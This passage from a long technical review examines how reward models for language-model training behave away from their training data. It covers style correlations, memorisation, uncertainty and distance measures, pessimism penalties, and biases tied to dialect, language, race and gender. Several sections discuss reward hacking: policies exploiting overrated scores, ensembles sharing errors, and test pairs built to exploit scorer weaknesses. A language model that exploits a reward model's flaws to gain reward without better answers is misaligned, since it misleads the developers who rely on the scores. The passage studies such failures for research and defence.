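| DeBERTa | 0.18 | not in the panel | −0.23 | 0.10 |

The correlations are small on average, with mean sizes from 0.08 to 0.12. Squaring a correlation roughly estimates the share of variation in score ranks associated with the measure, which is only 1% for a correlation of 0.1. The strongest individual correlations are about 0.2 to 0.4 in size, which corresponds to 4% to 16% of the variation.

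The pattern does not look much like self-preference. All five reward models had their highest correlation with Qwen2.5-7B, which none of them used as a base model. Skywork-Qwen-0.6B had a slightly negative correlation with its own base model. However, Fein and colleagues cite earlier work by Malik and colleagues, who found that reward models rank answers from their base model's lineage slightly higher on average.

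Fein and colleagues interpret the correlations as evidence that style contaminates the scores, but the correlations do not show that style causes the higher scores. Answers with a higher relative likelihood under Qwen2.5-7B may simply be better, which would also explain why five different reward models agree about them. The analysis did not control for quality. Each prompt in the dataset comes with a chosen and a rejected answer, so one could first check whether the chosen answers also have a higher relative likelihood under Qwen.

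Prompt offsets are another possible cause, because the correlations pool answers to different prompts. If a reward model gives higher scores to answers about programming, and Qwen2.5-7B is unusually good at predicting code, the correlation will be positive even if style never affects which of two answers to the same prompt scores higher. The correlations remained significant when the researchers used averages instead of medians, measured length differently or changed the panel. Those checks make it less likely that the correlations result from the choice of formula, but they do not rule out quality or prompt offsets as causes.

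If style does raise the scores, a language model that already writes in the favoured style would get extra reward when trained against the reward model, without giving better answers. Researchers could test the effect of style directly by having several language models express the same content in their own styles, having people confirm that the versions are equally good, and comparing the scores within each prompt.

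## Similarity to training cases, and caution far from them

A case can be no closer to the training data than when it is part of it. Reward models usually rank such pairs correctly, but they may have memorised the answer to one pair without learning anything that carries over to others. Counterfactual memorisation measures how much it matters that a model trained on a particular pair:

memorisation = average probability of the annotator's choice when the pair was in the training data − average probability when it was not

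Each probability comes from the Bradley–Terry formula, and the averages run over many reward models trained on different parts of the same dataset.

Suppose a user asked for the capital of Australia and preferred the answer "Canberra" to a long paragraph about the city. Reward models trained on this pair give the user's choice an average probability of 0.90, while models trained without it give 0.35. The memorisation is the difference, 0.55, and without the pair the models would usually pick the paragraph. Another pair might have averages of 0.95 and 0.90. Its memorisation is only 0.05, because the models learned nearly everything they needed from other pairs. But a pair with averages of 0.55 and 0.50 also has a memorisation of 0.05, even though the models hardly learned it, so the difference means little without the two averages.

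### What reward models memorise

Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, trained 25 reward models on each of two human preference datasets, PRISM (57,900 pairs) and COMMUNITY (137,000 pairs). For each pair, 20 models trained on it and the other five did not. The models were small, with about 1 billion parameters, but a reduced version of the experiment with a larger model led to the same conclusions.

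The models gave most pairs a high probability whether or not they had trained on them, and strong memorisation was rare. To find out which pairs the models had to memorise, the researchers labelled 84 features of each response, such as length and politeness, and added what the datasets recorded about users and language models. They trained a small neural network to predict memorisation from the differences between the two responses. The network explained 39% of the variation in memorisation on PRISM and 33% on COMMUNITY.

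The models memorised pairs most when the user strongly preferred one response. On PRISM, the probability they assigned to the user's choice rose steadily with the strength of the preference for pairs in the training data, but hardly changed for other pairs. Verhoeven and colleagues call this a misallocation, because an ideal reward model would learn obvious preferences as general rules and memorise only difficult exceptions. The training loss on PRISM used the strength of each preference, which may explain part of the result, but the pattern also appeared on COMMUNITY, where the loss did not use preference strength. Memorising close calls may not be better, because some of them are probably noise in the labels.

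*When Distance Distracts* (2025) suggests a possible mechanism. Under its formula for one training step on the added layer, the gap between a pair's two scores changes by η (1 − p) times the squared distance between the responses' hidden representations. If two pairs have the same p but one pair's representations are ten times as far apart, its gap changes a hundred times as much. The paper also found that, among pairs with nearly the same prediction error, those with more distant representations produced larger updates. If responses that differ greatly in appeal also tend to have distant representations, training would fit these easy pairs first. Neither study tested that link.

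PRISM's responses came from 21 language models, and which of them wrote a response was among the strongest predictors of memorisation. The reward models gave higher scores to responses from certain language models, largely the ones that people also preferred. When a user preferred a response from a less popular language model, the reward models often ranked the pair wrongly unless they had trained on it. In COMMUNITY, a single language model wrote all the responses in each comparison, but the reward models memorised the choices of a group of users recruited in a separate wave.

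On pairs they had not seen, the reward models tended to favour the longer or more complex response and the one that did what the user asked. They had to memorise exceptions, such as refusals and very short answers like "Canberra". When no training case was close enough to help, the models fell back on patterns that hold for most of the dataset rather than becoming neutral. A test set with the same users and writers as the training set would partly hide this, so Verhoeven and colleagues recommend holding out whole groups of users or whole language models. Their findings are associations, and the individual estimates are noisy because there were only five held-out models per pair.

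### Measuring distance from the training data

Few cases in use are exact copies of training pairs, so developers need a measure of how far away a new case is. One option is the distance between hidden representations, either to the nearest training cases or to the centre of a whole set. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) describes a penalty based on a distance that takes account of how much responses normally vary:

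distance = √((h − v)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − v))

Here h is the new response's representation, v is the average representation of a reference set, and Σ describes the set's spread in each direction. A shift of 3 counts as 1 in a direction where responses typically vary by 3, and as 6 in a direction where they vary by 0.5. The reference set consists of responses typical of the language model before reinforcement learning, which may not resemble the reward model's training pairs.

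The energy score needs only the reward model's outputs. LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023), in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, adapted it from image and text classifiers, whose outputs tend to be larger for inputs that resemble the training data. For two responses with scores r₁ and r₂,

energy = −log(e^r₁ + e^r₂)

and a higher value suggests an unfamiliar case. Given one pair of summaries translated from English and one original pair, the energy score told which was which about 73% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. With translated prompts and English summaries, it managed 63%.

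This measure is unreliable for models trained only on pairs, because adding a constant to every score for a prompt changes the energy but not the preference. For example, scores of 2.0 and 0.5 give an energy of −2.20. Subtracting 2 from both raises the energy to −0.20, as if the case had moved further from the training data. Two bad answers also get a high energy, even if they are similar to training cases.

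The most common measure of uncertainty is disagreement within an ensemble. Developers train several reward models with different random starting points or samples of the data, and measure the spread of their scores. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) points out that offsets between models distort this measure too. One model might score two answers 2.0 and 0.5 while another scores them 5.0 and 3.5. The models differ by 3 points on each answer but agree on which answer is better and by how much.

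Even without offsets, disagreement misses any mistake that all the models share. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, split each model's error into a shared part c and an individual part u. If these parts are independent, then for J models

variance of the average score's error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J

expected disagreement = Var(u) × (J − 1)/J

The table applies these formulas to two imagined ensembles of four models.

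| Ensemble | Var(c) | Var(u) | Disagreement | Variance of the average's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes the same mistakes | 1 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 1.01 |
| Makes different mistakes | 0 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

The models in the second ensemble disagree 25 times as much, but their average score is far more accurate. Afrin and Shihab also prove that it is impossible to detect a shared error from the scores alone. If every model adds a point to long answers, the scores are the same as if long answers were a point better, so finding the error requires an outside measure of quality. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that, with unbiased members, training against the ensemble approaches the best achievable result as the ensemble grows. But developers often build all the members from one base model, which can give them similar errors.

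### Accuracy and confidence under shift

LeVine and colleagues also tested how well a reward model works outside its training data. They had a small open model from OpenAssistant compare summaries, then translated the prompts, the summaries or both into French, Spanish and German. They measured both accuracy and calibration. When a well-calibrated model gives its choices an 80% probability, 80% of them are right. The calibration error is the average gap between stated probability and actual accuracy.

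| Prompt | Summaries | Accuracy (%) | Calibration error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3 | 14.5 |
| Translated | English | 70.3 | 10.8 |
| English | Translated | 65.7 | 20.0 |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4 | 19.8 |

Translating the summaries did much more harm than translating the prompt. In another test, LeVine and colleagues inserted, deleted or replaced a growing share of words at random. With moderate changes to the summaries, accuracy fell faster than the model's confidence, so the model became overconfident. With severe changes, its confidence collapsed too, and calibration became better than on the original text. The results for severe changes are weak evidence about the effect of distance because, as they acknowledge, scrambled summaries may no longer differ in quality. The overconfidence at moderate distance is the more useful finding because developers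 are least likely to notice a problem there.

The newer study by Xu and colleagues builds distance into the model. Their reward model compares two responses directly, which removes the offset, and computes

output = g / u

where g is the estimated difference in quality and u is an uncertainty that starts at 1 and grows with distance from the training data. If g is 1.5 and u is 1, the preferred response has an 82% chance of being better. If u is 3, the chance is 62%. The model still prefers the same response, only less confidently.

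A reward model trained on HelpSteer2 preferences had higher uncertainty on two benchmarks, RewardBench and RM-Bench, than on its training data or held-out pairs from the same source. Within each benchmark, accuracy fell as uncertainty rose. Uncertain pairs may also be harder for other reasons, so distance from the training data may not explain the whole drop.

How much accuracy a reward model loses far from its training cases depends on what has changed. After training on mathematics, the explicit reward models of Razin and colleagues kept their accuracy on mathematics in a new format but did no better than guessing on chat. Calibration can also survive a change in the cases. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) trained a small language model against a judge's estimates of whether its answers were correct. The answers changed during training, but for all 100 steps the average reward stayed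 0.04 to 0.06 below the true share of correct answers. The questions had an answer key, and a longer run might have exposed weaknesses that 100 steps did not.

### The argument for marking down unfamiliar answers

If reward models are less reliable far from their training data, developers might deliberately lower the scores of unfamiliar answers. The principle is called pessimism, and the argument for it runs as follows:

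1. A reward model makes larger errors on answers far from its training data.
2. Selection and training favour answers that the reward model overrates.
3. The answers they favour will therefore often be unfamiliar ones with inflated scores.
4. So developers should subtract something from the score of an unfamiliar answer.

The evidence on shifts supports the claim about larger errors as a tendency, with exceptions. The claim about selection is a matter of statistics. Suppose errors are as often negative as positive. Picking the highest-scoring answer still favours positive errors, and the more answers compete, the larger the winner's error tends to be. Afrin and Shihab prove that if the errors are no more extreme than a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the winner among K answers is overrated on average by at most

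σ × √(2 log K)

apart from any prompt offset. With σ = 0.5, this limit is 1.18 points for 16 answers and 1.77 for 512. If unfamiliar answers have a larger σ, more of the overrated winners will come from among them.

Uncertainty alone does not justify lowering the score of every unfamiliar answer. Suppose true quality follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the score adds an independent normal error. The best estimate of quality is then the score divided by (1 + error variance). If the error variance is 0.25 for familiar answers and 1 for unfamiliar ones, a score of 2 becomes 1.6 for a familiar answer and 1.0 for an unfamiliar one, while a score of −2 becomes −1.6 and −1.0. Uncertainty therefore moves scores towards the average, lowering high scores and raising low ones. Penalising all unfamiliar answers requires a further assumption, either that they are worse on average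 or that accepting a bad answer does more harm than missing a good one.

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, put a penalty into practice. They trained a small network to predict the reward model's hidden representation of a response, using typical responses from the language model. The network predicts well for responses like those and badly for unusual ones, so its prediction error serves as a measure of distance:

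adjusted score = score − λ × prediction error

The network's training data came only from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. A language model with 3 billion parameters then wrote 512 responses to each question in three benchmarks. The table gives the percentage of questions for which the selected response was correct.

| Selected by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
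| Reward model | 71.5 | 8.5 | 1.7 |
| Smallest prediction error | 80.3 | 11.9 | 22.1 |
| Adjusted score | 81.1 | 10.1 | 11.0 |

On GSM8K, the reward model alone reached 79.3% when selecting from fewer responses. Its selections got worse when there were more to choose from, as expected from the argument for caution, and the penalty largely prevented this decline.

Surprisingly, selecting the most typical response (the middle row), with no estimate of quality, beat the reward model on every benchmark and beat the combination on the two harder ones. Typical responses from a competent language model may be right more often. Format probably also mattered. The instructions required the final answer to follow a particular marker, and Yu and colleagues give an example of a response that the reward model rated very highly even though it had a wrong answer and no marker. The 1.7% accuracy on BIG-Bench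 Hard, which contains many multiple-choice questions, is well below guessing and suggests that many selected responses had no answer in a readable form. The experiment shows that a penalty can compensate for a weak reward model, but it is less convincing evidence that distance itself identifies errors.

Accuracy also depended on which features the network predicted. On GSM8K with 512 responses, the best accuracy was 74.9% when it predicted the features of a randomly initialised network, compared with 81.0% in the matching test with the reward model's features.

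### What caution costs

A penalty for distance from the training cases also lowers the scores of good but unusual answers, so a better answer in Scots can lose to a worse one in standard English. The developers deliberately made the adjusted score depend on familiarity as well as quality, so it fails the invariance condition by construction.

Yu and colleagues raise a similar objection to an earlier method, which treats all unfamiliar responses alike and so rules out better answers that are only slightly unusual. Their own penalty varies from response to response, but it still depends on how a response differs from typical ones, not on whether the difference is a flaw. Whether such a penalty is worthwhile depends on how many of the high-scoring unfamiliar answers are overrated and how many are good. That balance will differ between school mathematics, where most good solutions look alike,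 and creative writing, where good responses vary more.

Developers can avoid some of the drawbacks of this caution by reporting confidence separately from the score. A good answer in Scots would keep its score, with a warning that the training data contained little like it. Xu and colleagues use such a warning to send uncertain pairs of answers to a strong LLM judge that reasons before deciding, while a fast reward model handles the rest. On hard pairs in RM-Bench, a benchmark designed to separate content from style, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 was right 78.9% of the time and a leading reward model 46.6%. Sending the uncertain pairs to the judge improved accuracy more than sending the same number of random pairs, and using the resulting comparisons to train a language model also gave better results.

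Reporting uncertainty separately from the score works only if developers do something with the uncertain cases. Best-of-n selection has to return one answer, and training requires a score for each response, so a developer who cannot afford a second judge must still decide how much weight to give confidence. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) proposes that reward models output a distribution of possible scores, which a formula then converts into one cautious score for training. The original estimate and its uncertainty both remain available.

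### When distance and disagreement come apart

Every version of the argument depends on a measure that is high where the reward model is likely to be wrong. *RewardUQ* (2026) compared four methods: two kinds of ensemble, a method that randomly switches off parts of one model, and a Bayesian calculation on the added scoring layer. Each method gives a response a score and a range around that score. The model counts as confident about a pair of responses when their ranges do not overlap. With a good method, the model is confident about the pairs it ranks correctly and unsure about the rest.

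The Bayesian method led in most settings but fell behind an ensemble when both were trained on UltraFeedback. Model size and the starting model mattered more than the method. The two methods that leave the language model frozen did much better when they started from an existing reward model than from a general language model, presumably because their measure of uncertainty depends on how the frozen model represents cases. Gains shrank as models grew, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence. They did not test whether penalising uncertainty, by any of these measures, improves a language model in reinforcement learning.

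Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report a case in *Pessimism's Paradox* where distance and disagreement moved in opposite directions. They trained a 14-billion-parameter language model on preferences at three levels of conservatism, with higher levels keeping the model closer to its original behaviour. They then trained each version further against an ensemble of three reward models. They measured the angle-based (cosine) distance between a response's representation and the centre of the reward models' training data.

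From the least to the most conservative version, the distance fell from about 0.175 to 0.163, but disagreement rose from 1.80 to 2.09. Disagreement should have fallen too if it simply reflected distance. A measure of damage from exploiting the reward models rose from 31.1 to 145.8.

The study is a weak basis for a general rule. With three versions, any measure has a one in six chance of rising in perfect order by luck. The change in distance is small, and a response near the centre of a dataset is not necessarily near particular cases in it. The measurements also contradict the explanation in the paper's introduction and conclusion that conservative training pushes responses away from the reward models' training data. The damage measure is fragile because it divides rewards by their starting values. For one version, the resulting gap between learned and true reward reached about minus 3 million,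 which suggests division by a number close to zero.

Despite these problems, the experiment supports a narrower conclusion. A penalty on distance and a penalty on disagreement would have ranked the three versions in opposite orders, so a developer cannot treat the two measures as interchangeable. The members' different prompt offsets could explain some of the disagreement, because Sahoo and colleagues measured the spread of raw scores.

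### Similarity as a robot's reward

*DistAL* (O'Mahoney and Havoutis, 2026), a robotics paper, goes further than a penalty and uses similarity itself as the reward. It is based on the idea that a robot has probably gone wrong if its camera view no longer resembles any successful demonstration. At each moment, the reward is the negative of the average distance between the current image's representation and its ten nearest neighbours in the robot's training data. A second model learns to predict the total reward still to come. The researchers label a moment positive if it turned out better than predicted, and train the robot to act as it did at those moments.

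They first checked whether distance predicts failure. When they compared a failed attempt with a successful one, the failed attempt had the larger average distance 82% of the time across four test settings. The figure was 67% for single moments.

The next table compares success rates, in per cent, on simulated tasks and on two tasks with real robot arms. The success-or-failure reward subtracts a constant amount at each step and a large penalty for failing.

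| Training | Simulated tasks | Unplugging a cable | Removing a pen lid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original robot policy | 94.8 | 46 | 42 |
| Success-or-failure reward | 95.0 | 72 | 48 |
| Distance reward | 96.2 | 87 | 52 |

The distance reward did best in all three columns, but only the cable task shows a large gain over the success-or-failure reward. With 50 attempts per method, chance could still explain that 15-point lead, and the exact count is unclear because 87% of 50 is not a whole number. The difference between the two real tasks makes sense, because distance separated failed from successful attempts 94% of the time on the cable task and only 66% of the time on the pen task. A cable still in its socket is easy to see, but the image barely changes when the pen lid slips from a correct grip.

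Like critics of caution, O'Mahoney and Havoutis recognise that a robot could collect reward by lingering in familiar positions, or lose it for an unusual movement that rescues a failing attempt. They therefore keep the large penalty for failure so that similarity is never the only goal, but they do not test removing it. In simulations with altered lighting, the distance reward gave 93.3% success and the success-or-failure reward 95.6%. The gap is within the variation between runs, though it is consistent with the distance reward penalising harmless changes in appearance.

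Schaffer, Elkhayat and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Robot Rewarding*, propose to score the end of an attempt by its similarity to the final images of successful demonstrations:

score = exp(−d/τ)

Here d is the average squared distance to the nearest successful endings, and τ sets how quickly the score falls. With τ = 0.2, a distance of 0.02 gives a score of 0.90 and a distance of 0.2 gives 0.37. This method is similar to the nearest-neighbour scorer but uses only successful examples. It has the same problem, since a cube held just above a container may look almost exactly like a cube inside it.

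Schaffer and colleagues propose testing the reward on such near misses, with a target of accepting at most 2% of failures and at least 90% of successes. They also plan to compare robots trained with this reward against robots trained with human verdicts. None of these experiments has results yet. The only success rate they report, 28 of 50 attempts, is for their existing robot, which learned by imitating demonstrations and was not trained with the similarity reward.

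## Closeness of the people and language a case concerns

The phrasing of an answer in ordinary, fluent Yoruba is familiar to anyone who reads the language, but the answer is far from the English text that dominates most preference data. Tests of proximity therefore keep the content of two cases the same and change only the language or the people concerned. This usually changes familiarity too, but in the LLM judges that Zhou and colleagues studied, language had an effect beyond that of perplexity. The effect was largest for languages with little training data, such as Yoruba.

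### African American Language

In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on African American Language (AAL), a variety of English that many Black people in the United States and Canada speak. They took 1,843 non-programming items from RewardBench and converted each prompt and its two responses into AAL, using grammar and spelling rules that AAL speakers had helped to validate in earlier work. For example, "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" became "What my partner iPhone PIN?". They call the original dialect White Mainstream English.

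Every model ranked the AAL items less accurately than the mainstream English ones. Average accuracy fell from 78% to 74%, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 models. In the PIN example, one model scored a refusal above an answer that gave out a PIN when the text was in mainstream English, but reversed that ranking when the text was in AAL. Both responses to an item were in the same dialect, so a uniform penalty on AAL would not have changed the rankings. Either the models were worse at telling good AAL answers from bad ones, or the conversion blurred the difference between them.

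Mire and colleagues also compared scores for the same text in both dialects. They report Cohen's d, the average difference divided by a standard deviation, where 0.8 conventionally counts as large. On the converted items, all 17 models scored mainstream English higher, with d from 0.44 to 1.03. But on 2,365 pairs written by people, d ranged from −0.65 to 0.34. Six models scored mainstream English higher, nine scored AAL higher, and two showed no clear difference.

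The direction of translation may explain part of this conflict. In the converted items, the mainstream version is the original, and reviewers had rated the naturalness of similar AAL conversions at about 3 out of 5. In the human pairs, most of the AAL texts were original tweets that people translated into mainstream English. A reward model that favoured originals over translations would produce a difference in this direction. The human pairs also had no prompts, and tweets are unlike the answers that reward models usually score, so the size of the preference is uncertain.

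### The same items in other languages

*M-RewardBench* (Gureja, Miranda and colleagues, 2024) translated RewardBench into 23 languages with Google Translate and had people check the translations. LLM judges performed 3% worse on average than in English, while reward models with a scoring layer and implicit reward models both performed more than 8% worse. The table shows accuracy in per cent for four of the stronger models, with each model's highest and lowest scores across 22 languages.

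| Model | Type | Average | Highest | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | LLM judge | 83.5 | 85.2 (French) | 81.9 (Persian) |
| URM Llama 3.1 8B | scoring layer | 76.2 | 79.8 (Spanish) | 64.0 (Hebrew) |
| BTRM Qwen 2 7B | scoring layer | 70.5 | 75.5 (Portuguese) | 60.5 (Greek) |
| Tülu 2 13B DPO | implicit | 68.1 | 73.6 (German) | 57.5 (Persian) |

Poor translations account for some of the loss in accuracy, since Gureja and colleagues found higher accuracy with better translations. Average accuracy can also hide differences between a model's choices in English and in other languages. Gemma 2 9B was more accurate across languages than Llama 3 70B, but its choices in other languages matched its English choices less often than Llama's did.

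Newer reward models' scores may shift less between languages. *CroCo* (2026) used Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B to score answers that one language model had written in several languages. The average scores differed by at most about 0.9 points between languages, while scores within a language had a standard deviation of about 6. However, the answers were not translations of one another, and similar averages do not show that the model ranks answers equally well in every language.

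In *Does the Judge Prefer English?*, Yin (2026) had four LLM judges compare the same 419 pairs of answers in English, in Chinese and in a mixture of the two. Moving from English to Chinese lowered accuracy by 2.7 to 6.0 percentage points and changed 11.1% to 14.4% of the judges' choices. Some of those changes probably reflect general instability, because Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its choice in 14.2% of cases when the language changed and in 13.6% of the English pairs when only the order of the answers changed. An English paraphrase would have been a useful control.

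Yin also asked the judges to compare a good English answer with its Chinese translation. They called a tie 82% to 98% of the time, and otherwise chose Chinese more often than English. Zhou and colleagues, by contrast, found that most judges favoured English. Their judges had to choose between a right and a wrong answer in different languages, with no option to call a tie. A judge that can't identify the right answer may choose by language, even if it shows no language preference when it identifies two answers as equivalent.

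### Naming the person

In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) held the language constant and changed the person. They wrote pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they mentioned a Black or a white person, or a woman or a man. They selected pairs where race or gender should not matter, such as requests for cooking instructions, and used the Skywork model from *CroCo* to score identical answers under both prompts. On average, an answer scored 0.24 points higher when the prompt mentioned a white person rather than a Black person, and 0.24 points higher when it mentioned a man rather than a woman.

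A prompt offset could produce this result without affecting which answer to a prompt wins. To check, Demir and colleagues split the answers according to which prompt a language model had been answering when it wrote them. Answers written for the white person's prompt gained 0.331 points under that prompt, but answers written for the Black person's prompt gained only 0.153. If c is a constant preference for the white person's prompt and b is a bonus for an answer scored under its own prompt, then

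c + b = 0.331 and c − b = 0.153, so c = 0.242 and b = 0.089.

For gender, b was about 0.15. This bonus affects which answer wins, so it rewards a language model for treating the two people differently. When Demir and colleagues trained a small language model against the reward model, the language model's bias on discrimination tests grew. Their remedies, which compared rewards or responses across the two versions of a prompt, slowed this growth but did not prevent it.

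Reward models differ in which groups they favor. *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models* (Kumar, He and colleagues, 2025) tested for such preferences by adding a sentence to the start of an answer. One reward model, trained on legal advice from Reddit, preferred an answer that began "I am a woman" to the same answer beginning "I am a man" about 90% of the time. It also preferred "I am black" to "I am white" 79% of the time. Yet when the better answer began "I am a man" and the worse one "I am a woman", accuracy fell by only 9 points, from 79% to 70%. The preference was consistent but usually smaller than the difference in score between a good and a bad answer.

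### Words for groups

Christian and colleagues used reward models to score every one-token answer to a question asking for the greatest thing ever, and found very low scores for some identity groups. One model gave "blacks" −9.25, close to the −9.31 it gave "killers". Another gave "homosexuals" −11.31, among the lowest scores in its vocabulary, alongside fragments of computer code.

The researchers suggest that harmlessness training caused this. Prompts and responses that mention these groups are often hateful, so annotators reject them, and the model learns to associate the words themselves with bad responses. This explanation fits preference training, in which anything more common in rejected than in chosen responses tends to lower a response's score. Appearing often in the training data therefore may not help a group if most of those appearances are in rejected responses.

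The cause is still a conjecture. Any group's name is an odd answer to the question, so the fairest comparison is with matched words such as "whites" and "heterosexuals". The explanation could be tested directly by counting how often each word appears in chosen and rejected responses, then retraining with those counts balanced.

### Images that change race

In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when reward models guide image generation. A text-to-image model turns random noise into a picture, and they repeatedly adjusted that noise to raise the picture's score from a reward model. The prompts, such as "a photo of a doctor", mentioned neither race nor gender. The researchers chose starting noise that produced people of particular groups, and classified each image before and after the adjustments by comparing it with portraits of people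 who had reported their own race.

| Score being raised | Black subjects reclassified as White (%) | White subjects still classified as White (%) |
|---|---|---|
| HPS | 86.1 | 99.1 |
| ImageReward | 80.5 | 96.7 |
| CLIP | 32.8 | 86.6 |
| PickScore | 8.0 | 78.4 |
| Aesthetic score | 5.7 | 63.6 |
| Fine detail (baseline with no training data) | 10.4 | 90.3 |

HPS and ImageReward had by far the largest effects, while PickScore and the aesthetic score changed fewer Black subjects to White than the baseline did. Repeated adjustment alone cannot explain the difference, because only 23.6% and 21.3% of Black subjects became White when the researchers lowered the HPS and ImageReward scores instead of raising them. The classifier used a version of CLIP, which is also the starting point for HPS, so it may have reacted to features that people would not notice. But the published examples include visible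 changes in skin tone.

On sets of images that differed mainly in race and gender, HPS and ImageReward generally ranked White subjects highest, even for negative prompts such as "dishonest". Across the reward models, scores for men and women in various occupations also tended to follow women's share of those jobs in the United States. This suggests that the models score typical cases higher, though the images sometimes also differed in details such as earrings or background.

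A reward model that does not change the race of the people depicted can still treat groups differently in other ways. Raising scores on PickScore increased the rate of sexualised images by 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men.

### When the user's own dialect is better

Because some users want a reply in Scots, a Scots reply and an English one need not score the same. The comparison that should stay fixed is between a good and a bad answer when someone translates the whole case:

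r(x, good) − r(x, bad) = r(x′, good′) − r(x′, bad′)

Here x is the prompt in English, x′ is the same prompt in Scots, and good′ and bad′ are the two answers in Scots. Any offset that depends only on the prompt cancels on each side. At a minimum, the better answer should score higher in both languages. A reward model can meet this condition and still give higher scores to Scots replies when the question is in Scots.

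M-RewardBench and the accuracy test by Mire and colleagues check the minimum version of this condition. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* instead translated responses into ten languages, kept the prompt in its original language, and treated any difference in score as inconsistency. Two of the reward models it tested tended to score English responses higher. But a lower score for a French reply to a Chinese question can be correct, because the user may not read French.

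Mire and colleagues tested whether reward models favour replies in the user's dialect. When the prompt was in mainstream English, the models preferred the mainstream reply by an average d of 0.62. When it was in African American Language, they still preferred the mainstream reply, by 0.57. The preference hardly changed, whereas it would have reversed if the models had rewarded replies that matched the user's dialect.

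Whether it should have reversed depends on the user. Mire and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which AAL speakers rated a chatbot using AAL as less trustworthy and less suited to its role than one using standard English. A fair test of matching would therefore have users say which dialect they want.

Demir and colleagues allow for such cases by labelling each pair of prompts before testing. They labelled 1,737 of their 2,582 pairs as needing the same answer and 379 as needing different ones, such as requests for notable female or male filmmakers. For the other 466, such as requests for advice before a blind date, they accept either the same answer or different ones. An AAL prompt from a user who has not stated a preference would arguably belong in this last group. Demir and colleagues acknowledge that people can dispute these labels. *Post-Training Language Models for Crosslingual Consistency*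 (2026) also warns that enforcing the same answers across languages too strictly can erase real cultural differences in what is correct.

### Distance in place and time

Tests of distance in place or time could also change one detail of a prompt. Suppose a user in London asks how much simple interest a loan of 1,000 earns in three years at 5% a year. One answer gives 150 and the other gives 105. Moving the user to Lilongwe, or dating the loan to 1890 instead of 2020, doesn't change the arithmetic, so the gap between the two answers' scores should stay the same. Both versions should use modern wording, because old-fashioned English would also change how familiar the text is.

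"Lilongwe" is also a rarer word than "London", and any change of name might shift the scores slightly. Changing the user's city from London to Leeds would show how much of the effect comes from changing the name at all. The new place or date would also have to leave the facts unchanged, which it might not in a question about local law or the price of medicine.

Other pairs should make the correct answer depend on the place or date, since a scorer that ignored both would pass the loan test. For place, a farmer could ask whether to plant maize in May or November. May is right near London and November is right near Lilongwe, where the rains begin late in the year, so the ranking of the two answers should reverse. For date, the question could be how many planets astronomers recognised in the solar system in a given year. The answer is nine for 1990 and eight for 2020, but a reward model biased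 towards the present would score "eight" higher for both years.

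## What a passed or failed test shows

The result of a test of nearness, such as a fall in accuracy after rewording, supports a conclusion about a reward model only with further premises. A failed test supports a narrow conclusion fairly well, but concluding from a passed test that scores track quality requires much more support.

### When the score changes

The argument from a failed test is:

1. Two cases differ only in nearness.
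2. They are equal in quality.
3. The reward model gives them different scores.
4. So the score depends on nearness.

The argument is valid, so an objection has to dispute one of its premises. A rewrite may have changed something besides what it was meant to change, or familiar wording may have improved the answer by making it clearer. If the two cases have different prompts, the dependence may also be just a prompt offset.

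Even if every premise is true, the reward model may still pay attention to quality. Suppose two reward models score four answers about combining painkillers:

| Answer | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Safe advice, stock wording | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Safe advice, unusual wording | 2.6 | 1.0 |
| Dangerous advice, stock wording | 1.0 | 2.6 |
| Dangerous advice, unusual wording | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Both models fail an invariance test, because the safe answer loses points when its wording becomes unusual. But model A subtracts 0.4 for unusual wording and 2.0 for dangerous advice, so it ranks both safe answers above both dangerous ones. Model B subtracts 2.0 for unusual wording and 0.4 for dangerous advice, so it ranks dangerous advice in standard wording above safe advice in unusual wording.

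The effect of nearness divided by the effect of quality is a more useful figure. It is 0.2 for model A and 5 for model B, and it can be compared between reward models whose scores have different scales. However, the ratio depends on the difference in quality that the tester chooses. A nearness effect of 0.4 is small compared with the gap between safe and dangerous advice, but it could reverse the order of two safe answers that differ only in how well they explain the dose.

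Kumar and colleagues found a preference for "I am a woman" over "I am a man." Like model A's preference, it was consistent but usually too small to rank a bad answer above a good one.

### When the score stays the same

The argument from a passed test is more ambitious:

1. The score stayed the same when only nearness changed.
2. The tested changes cover the variation that the model will meet in use.
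3. The score responds to quality.
4. So the score tracks quality.

The premise about quality is necessary because a constant score would pass any invariance test.

A test that finds no change describes only the answers it sampled. Suppose a reward model greatly overrates 1% of the answers in an unusual format. A test with 100 answers in that format has a 37% chance of including none of the overrated ones. If a test finds no failures in 100 cases, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3% (the 95% upper confidence bound).

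Testing more cases of the same kind would not reveal failures on other kinds of variation. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight open reward models, with 0.6 to 20 billion parameters, on pairs of a sound response and one designed to exploit a scorer's weaknesses. On average, the models preferred the sound response in 67.5% to 84.1% of pairs. But every model did poorly in at least one category, and several did worse than guessing in some. In the hedge-stripping category, one model chose the sound response 21.4% of the time and another 40%.

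InternLM2-20B, the largest of the eight models, did worse than several smaller ones in most categories. It was also the only model whose accuracy did not fall when Wu and colleagues swapped the answer formats of mathematics solutions, so passing that test evidently did not make it robust to other kinds of change.

### Labels that share the bias

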